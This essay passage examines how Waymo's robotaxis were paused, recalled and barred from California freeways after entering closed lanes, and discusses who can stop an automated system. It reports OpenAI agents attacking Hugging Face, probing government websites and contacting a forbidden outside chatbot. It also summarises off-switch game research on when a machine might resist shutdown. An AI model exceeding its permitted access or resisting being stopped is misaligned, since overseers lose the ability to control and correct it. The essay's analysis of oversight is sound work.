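| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes | The committee restricts freeway driving again the next day |
| 8 June | Waymo's safety board reviews the incidents | It decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
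| 25 June | New software is on many of the cars | Waymo starts to return to freeways |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight cars enter closed lanes | On 6 November Waymo makes a change to reduce the cars' exposure to closures |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter lanes closed with cones | Waymo adds restrictions on 10 and 11 November, and California bars it from the state's freeways on 11 November |
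| 19 November | California's order has been public for two days | Waymo files a recall of 4,488 vehicles |

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, also cited an incident involving a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The highway patrol was running a traffic break, in which a police car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back while crews clear the road ahead. Most drivers who have never seen one slow down and stay behind the police car, as Hogan remembers doing in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. The Waymo car tried to pass and briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it.

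Reports give different dates for one of the two incidents that the DMV cited, in which three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates it to 5 November and the other incident, the traffic break, to 6 November. But KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), published on 17 November, placed the Burlingame incident in the previous week, which fits the three cars that Waymo reported for 9 November. There may have been one such incident or two. In either case, three cars entered a closure three days after Waymo made a change meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", as quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

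The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then announced that it had also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, telling Engadget that it did so "to evaluate our performance" (*Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026). This wider pause may have begun about a week before the announcement. Tiền Phong reports that Waymo had applied an interim measure to all 4,488 vehicles by 11 November, and Rivers describes that measure as keeping the cars off highways. On 30 November, freeway trips were still suspended while Waymo worked on a fix.

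The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* describes this as the second pause since the launch. Including the April restriction, Waymo had limited its freeway driving at least three times in seven months.

### The evidence behind the June return

After the April incidents, Waymo lifted its restriction once it had put "operational mitigations" in place. These did not prevent the incursions of 18 May, which had a different cause. In April the cars had failed to recognise signs at closed ramps, whereas in May they drove between cones because the software gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the roadworks, or both. Elliot Slade, a passenger, told CBS News that his car sped up during a ride that month when he could see construction signs, lights and police in the distance.

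This time the committee set a stricter condition, keeping freeway driving restricted until Waymo had identified and dealt with the root causes. In the version of its filing that NHTSA dated 17 June, Waymo promised only software improvements and "additional operational protocols". By 2 July it had described the remedy in more detail. The new software recognised roadworks better, gave them more weight against other hazards and slowed down when the car might be in a construction zone. Waymo had also improved its handling of planned closures and made more remote assistance available to cars that entered one.

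This was a sensible remedy. It addressed both suspected causes and added a fallback for when the car was unsure. But neither version of the filing contains a test result. Waymo did not state how many closures the new software had handled, how many it had missed, or what failure rate would have been low enough. It may have had good evidence, but outsiders could not judge it. The return began nine days after the first cars received the software and four days before the last ones did. (Engadget dates the return to July, perhaps because Waymo restored the service gradually.)

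The record since then is ambiguous. Waymo reported 13 incursions in 38 days in the spring and 11 in 40 days in the autumn. By autumn it was offering freeway rides in more cities, so incursions per mile may have fallen, but Waymo has not published the mileage. Its November count starts on 1 October. If there really were no incursions in the 98 days after 25 June, the remedy may have worked at first, until a later change in the software, the routes or the roadworks made it ineffective. Because the cars share their software, the seven incursions on 18 May are closer to one failed test than to seven independent ones.

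### Who can stop a system

Waymo develops its cars' software, owns the cars and runs the service, so it can change where every car drives within a day or so. It also learns of a fault first. These are good reasons to give the developer the first responsibility for stopping a system, and in May Waymo acted one day after the incidents. When the developer and the operator are separate organisations, the operator can usually stop using a system but cannot repair it, as with the Michigan hospital that switched off its sepsis alerts. People who neither develop nor operate a system can only ask for it to be stopped, as Austin's school district did.

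NHTSA has limited power over when a recalled system returns. The agency can investigate a defect and order a recall, but it does not license driverless services or approve a software remedy before a company uses it. In its letter to Waymo, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), NHTSA acknowledged the June recall, noted that the remedy was still under development, and reminded the company to file eight quarterly reports followed by three annual ones. Waymo's cars started to return to freeways eight days later. The reports may help NHTSA notice that a remedy has failed, but they do not delay a return until somebody has checked the remedy.

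A recall does not necessarily take a car off the road either. On 19 November Waymo filed a second recall, also covering 4,488 vehicles, for a fault at junctions where police direct traffic by hand. In May, according to Tiền Phong, a car correctly stopped for an officer, but after passing vehicles hid the officer from view, it drove on without a signal and collided with another vehicle. The software had not retained the instruction once the officer was out of view. Cruise's car made a similar error when it stopped for a possible pedestrian and then drove on. Waymo had finished installing the correction on 6 November, before it filed the recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The cars kept driving on city streets for the roughly six months between the collision and the end of the update.

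Companies need a permit from California's DMV to run driverless cars, so the DMV can stop them by suspending it, as it did to Cruise in October 2023. Rules that the state adopted in 2026 also let the DMV restrict part of an operation, for example by limiting the number of cars or where, how fast and in what weather they may drive. The November order against Waymo restricted its service in this way. It barred the cars from freeways but left the rest of the service running, which Waymo said came to over half a million trips a week.

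A regulator can act on weaker evidence when it can restrict part of a service instead of suspending all of it. By the rule used earlier for flooded roads, stopping is worthwhile when the probability of harm times its size exceeds the harm done by stopping. Suppose that a fault, if real, would do 1,000 units of harm, that suspending the whole service would do 100, and that closing only the freeways to it would do 10. The regulator should suspend the service only if the fault is more than 10% likely to be real, but it should close the freeways if the fault is more than 1% likely. The restriction must cover the situations where the fault occurs, however. Keeping Waymo off freeways does not prevent errors around police officers at city junctions, and the DMV has no authority outside its state.

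The European Union's AI Act divides the powers differently. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can stop it, understand its limits and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Under other articles, a developer that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it; an organisation using a system that may present a risk must suspend its use; and national authorities can order a withdrawal.

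None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit. The National Law Review reported that an amendment that entered into force in July delayed them to 2 December 2027 for those uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Cars fall mainly under separate vehicle-approval law, so Article 14 would not directly govern a robotaxi even after these dates.

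### Who bears the cost of stopping

A company that pauses a service loses revenue, while much of the harm from continuing falls on other people. Suppose one more day of freeway driving would cause an expected 100 units of harm, mostly to road workers, and the company would bear 30 of these through compensation and lost customers. If the company paused for that day, it would lose 50 units, and passengers would lose 20 through longer or more expensive trips. The pause is worthwhile overall because it prevents 100 units of harm and causes losses of 70. But the company would lose 50 by pausing and only 30 by continuing, so it has a reason to continue.

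A regulator can have the opposite incentive, to keep a system off for too long. If a repair cuts the expected harm to 40 units a day, the pause does more harm than it prevents and should end. But a regulator whom the public would blame for a worker's death, and not for slower taxi rides, may prefer to keep the pause in place.

Waymo bears a larger share of the harm than damages alone suggest, because a serious accident could end its whole business. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis about 14 months after the crash in San Francisco. That risk may help explain why Waymo restricted its cars so quickly in May. It acted more slowly in the autumn, when eight cars entered closed lanes over five weeks and the change of 6 November left the freeway service running.

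Waymo has stressed that the autumn incursions caused no collisions or injuries, but 11 cases are weak evidence that such incursions are safe. Even if each had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, there would be about a 5% chance that none of the 11 did. The evidence is weaker still because the cars came in groups, so there were fewer than 11 independent cases.

Withdrawing a system needlessly also does harm, though nobody can say how much in this case. Engadget notes that losing the freeways can change the routes, length and cost of rides. Some passengers will spend longer on city streets, which have more junctions, and others will take a human-driven car on the freeway. Waymo's published comparisons with human drivers exclude freeways, so they do not show whether its passengers were safer there than they would be with a human driver. The Los Angeles Times found that Waymo's overall crash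 rate per million miles was falling, but a fault that occurs only at lane closures would hardly affect that rate.

### What a stop control is worth

*The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017), is a mathematical model of when a machine has a reason to let a person stop it. The machine is considering an action whose value to the person, U, it does not know for certain. It can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait while the person either allows it or presses the off switch. The machine wants what the person wants. A person who knows U and never makes a mistake allows the action only if U is above zero, so waiting is worth

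average of max(U, 0)

Deferring to a perfect overseer is never worth less than acting at once or switching off. Suppose an action brings +10 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. Deferring keeps the gains and avoids the losses, so it is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8.

Now let the overseer make the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. The machine loses some good actions and carries out some bad ones, so deferring is worth

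0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 30 × e = 8 − 14e

This equals 2 when e is 6/14, or about 43%. An overseer who is wrong two times in five is still slightly better than none. But the result depends heavily on how sure the machine is that its action is good:

| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect overseer | Overseer's error rate at which deferring stops paying |
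|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 8 | 43% |
| 95% | 8 | 9.5 | 14% |
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.9 | 3% |

An overconfident machine will therefore act when it should defer to its overseer. If it is 99% confident when the true figure is 80%, and the overseer errs 10% of the time, it will estimate that acting is worth 9.6 and deferring 8.9, so it will act. Acting is actually worth 2 and deferring 6.6. The experiments on distorted photographs found overconfidence of about this size in unfamiliar conditions, where an off switch matters most.

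Later work weakened the model's reassuring conclusion. *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) showed that when people make mistakes, a robot that infers their real preferences and sometimes disobeys can serve them better than one that always obeys. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) pointed out that a machine with a mistaken model of what people want can become certain of the wrong thing and ignore the off switch. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that a machine might not value learning what people want, or might not expect to learn it by waiting.

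*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, models a machine that has information its overseer lacks. If a certain kind of action has an average value of −2 to the overseer, a sensible overseer who knows only this will always stop it. But if the machine has information that the value in this particular case will be +10, it serves the overseer better by avoiding the switch. A machine with the right goals can therefore have a reason to resist being stopped, even by a perfectly rational overseer. The overseer could not easily distinguish this machine from one that was wrong, which is a good reason to build a switch that works whether or not the machine agrees.

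The game assumes that the machine and the overseer value the same outcomes, but a company and a regulator weigh lost revenue and other people's risk differently. A company that knows more than its regulator may be right that a stop is a mistake, but it also has a financial reason to think so. This justifies giving the regulator its own power to stop the system. The value of that power still depends on how often the regulator is wrong, and therefore on how much evidence it can get from the company.

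### OpenAI's pauses

In 2026 OpenAI withdrew systems with a far wider range of uses than a robotaxi. Its most capable models can work as general-purpose agents that carry out long computer tasks with tools such as web browsers. During a test in July, a large group of these agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It held its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026).

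A second pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, attributed it to an incident on 20 September in which an agent in training contacted an outside chatbot that it was not supposed to reach. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would also pause all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents during the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. As far as public reports show, it had not announced an end to the pause by 7 October 2026.

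OpenAI developed and operated the system and judged whether its own condition was met, as Waymo did in June. The condition may be cautious, since OpenAI gave up valuable work without an order from any regulator. But it names no measurement that an outsider could check, so no one could have learned from it in advance what would end the pause.

A general-purpose agent is also harder to restrict narrowly. A robotaxi barred from freeways can still do most of its work on city streets. An agent needs tools for nearly all its useful work, so pausing tool use stops most of what it does, and a narrower pause might not cover the next kind of failure.

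### Setting the conditions for a return

The DMV has told Waymo that its restriction will remain until the company demonstrates effective corrective action. According to CBS News, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations, and the department will then decide whether freeway service can resume. This condition is stronger than the June one because Waymo has to convince the department. The department has not published a timetable or a required success rate.

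A success rate should be measured per closure instead of per mile, since most freeway miles contain no roadworks. By the 3/r rule, the software would have to pass about 3,000 independent closures without entering any to show that it enters fewer than one in 1,000. If Waymo's test cars passed 50 closures a night (an assumed figure), this would take 60 nights. At that rate, the cars would have passed 450 closures in the nine nights between the first software updates and the June return. Even without a failure, this would show only that the failure rate is below one in 150. Waymo also had five weeks of restricted service to test earlier versions.

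Even one failure in 1,000 closures might be too many. If the whole fleet met 200 closures a night, it would have an incursion about every five nights, not much better than in the spring. Reducing incursions to one a year would mean failing at only one closure in 73,000, and showing this by driving would take about 219,000 closures without a failure. At 50 closures a night, the tests would last 12 years.

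Waymo therefore has to combine test drives with measures that rely less on the cars recognising closures. Lists of planned roadworks can keep cars away from many closures, and a car that slows down early does less harm if it enters one. Engineers can also replay recorded closures and stage new ones on a track. The failures so far involved ramp signs in April, cones in May, and cones, patrol cars and construction vehicles in the autumn, and a remedy tested only on the last failure would have passed each time. The tests should therefore include kinds of closure that have not yet caused an incursion.

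It is unclear where Waymo can collect this evidence. The company told CBS News that it would continue testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. KQED reports that California's order covers testing as well as operation, and Engadget expects Waymo to test with human drivers outside the state. If the order prevents supervised tests, Waymo would find it harder to meet the order's condition, and results from Arizona may not apply to the way Californian crews close a lane.

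California's DMV could also use its power to impose narrow restrictions when a service returns. Crews do much freeway work at night, so the DMV could first allow only daytime trips, on a few routes and with a limited number of cars. This would restore part of the service with less exposure to the fault. The DMV and the company could agree beforehand which events would end the trial. If they agreed, for example, that any entry into an active work zone stops freeway driving that night, nobody would have to weigh lost revenue against workers' safety in the hours after an incident.
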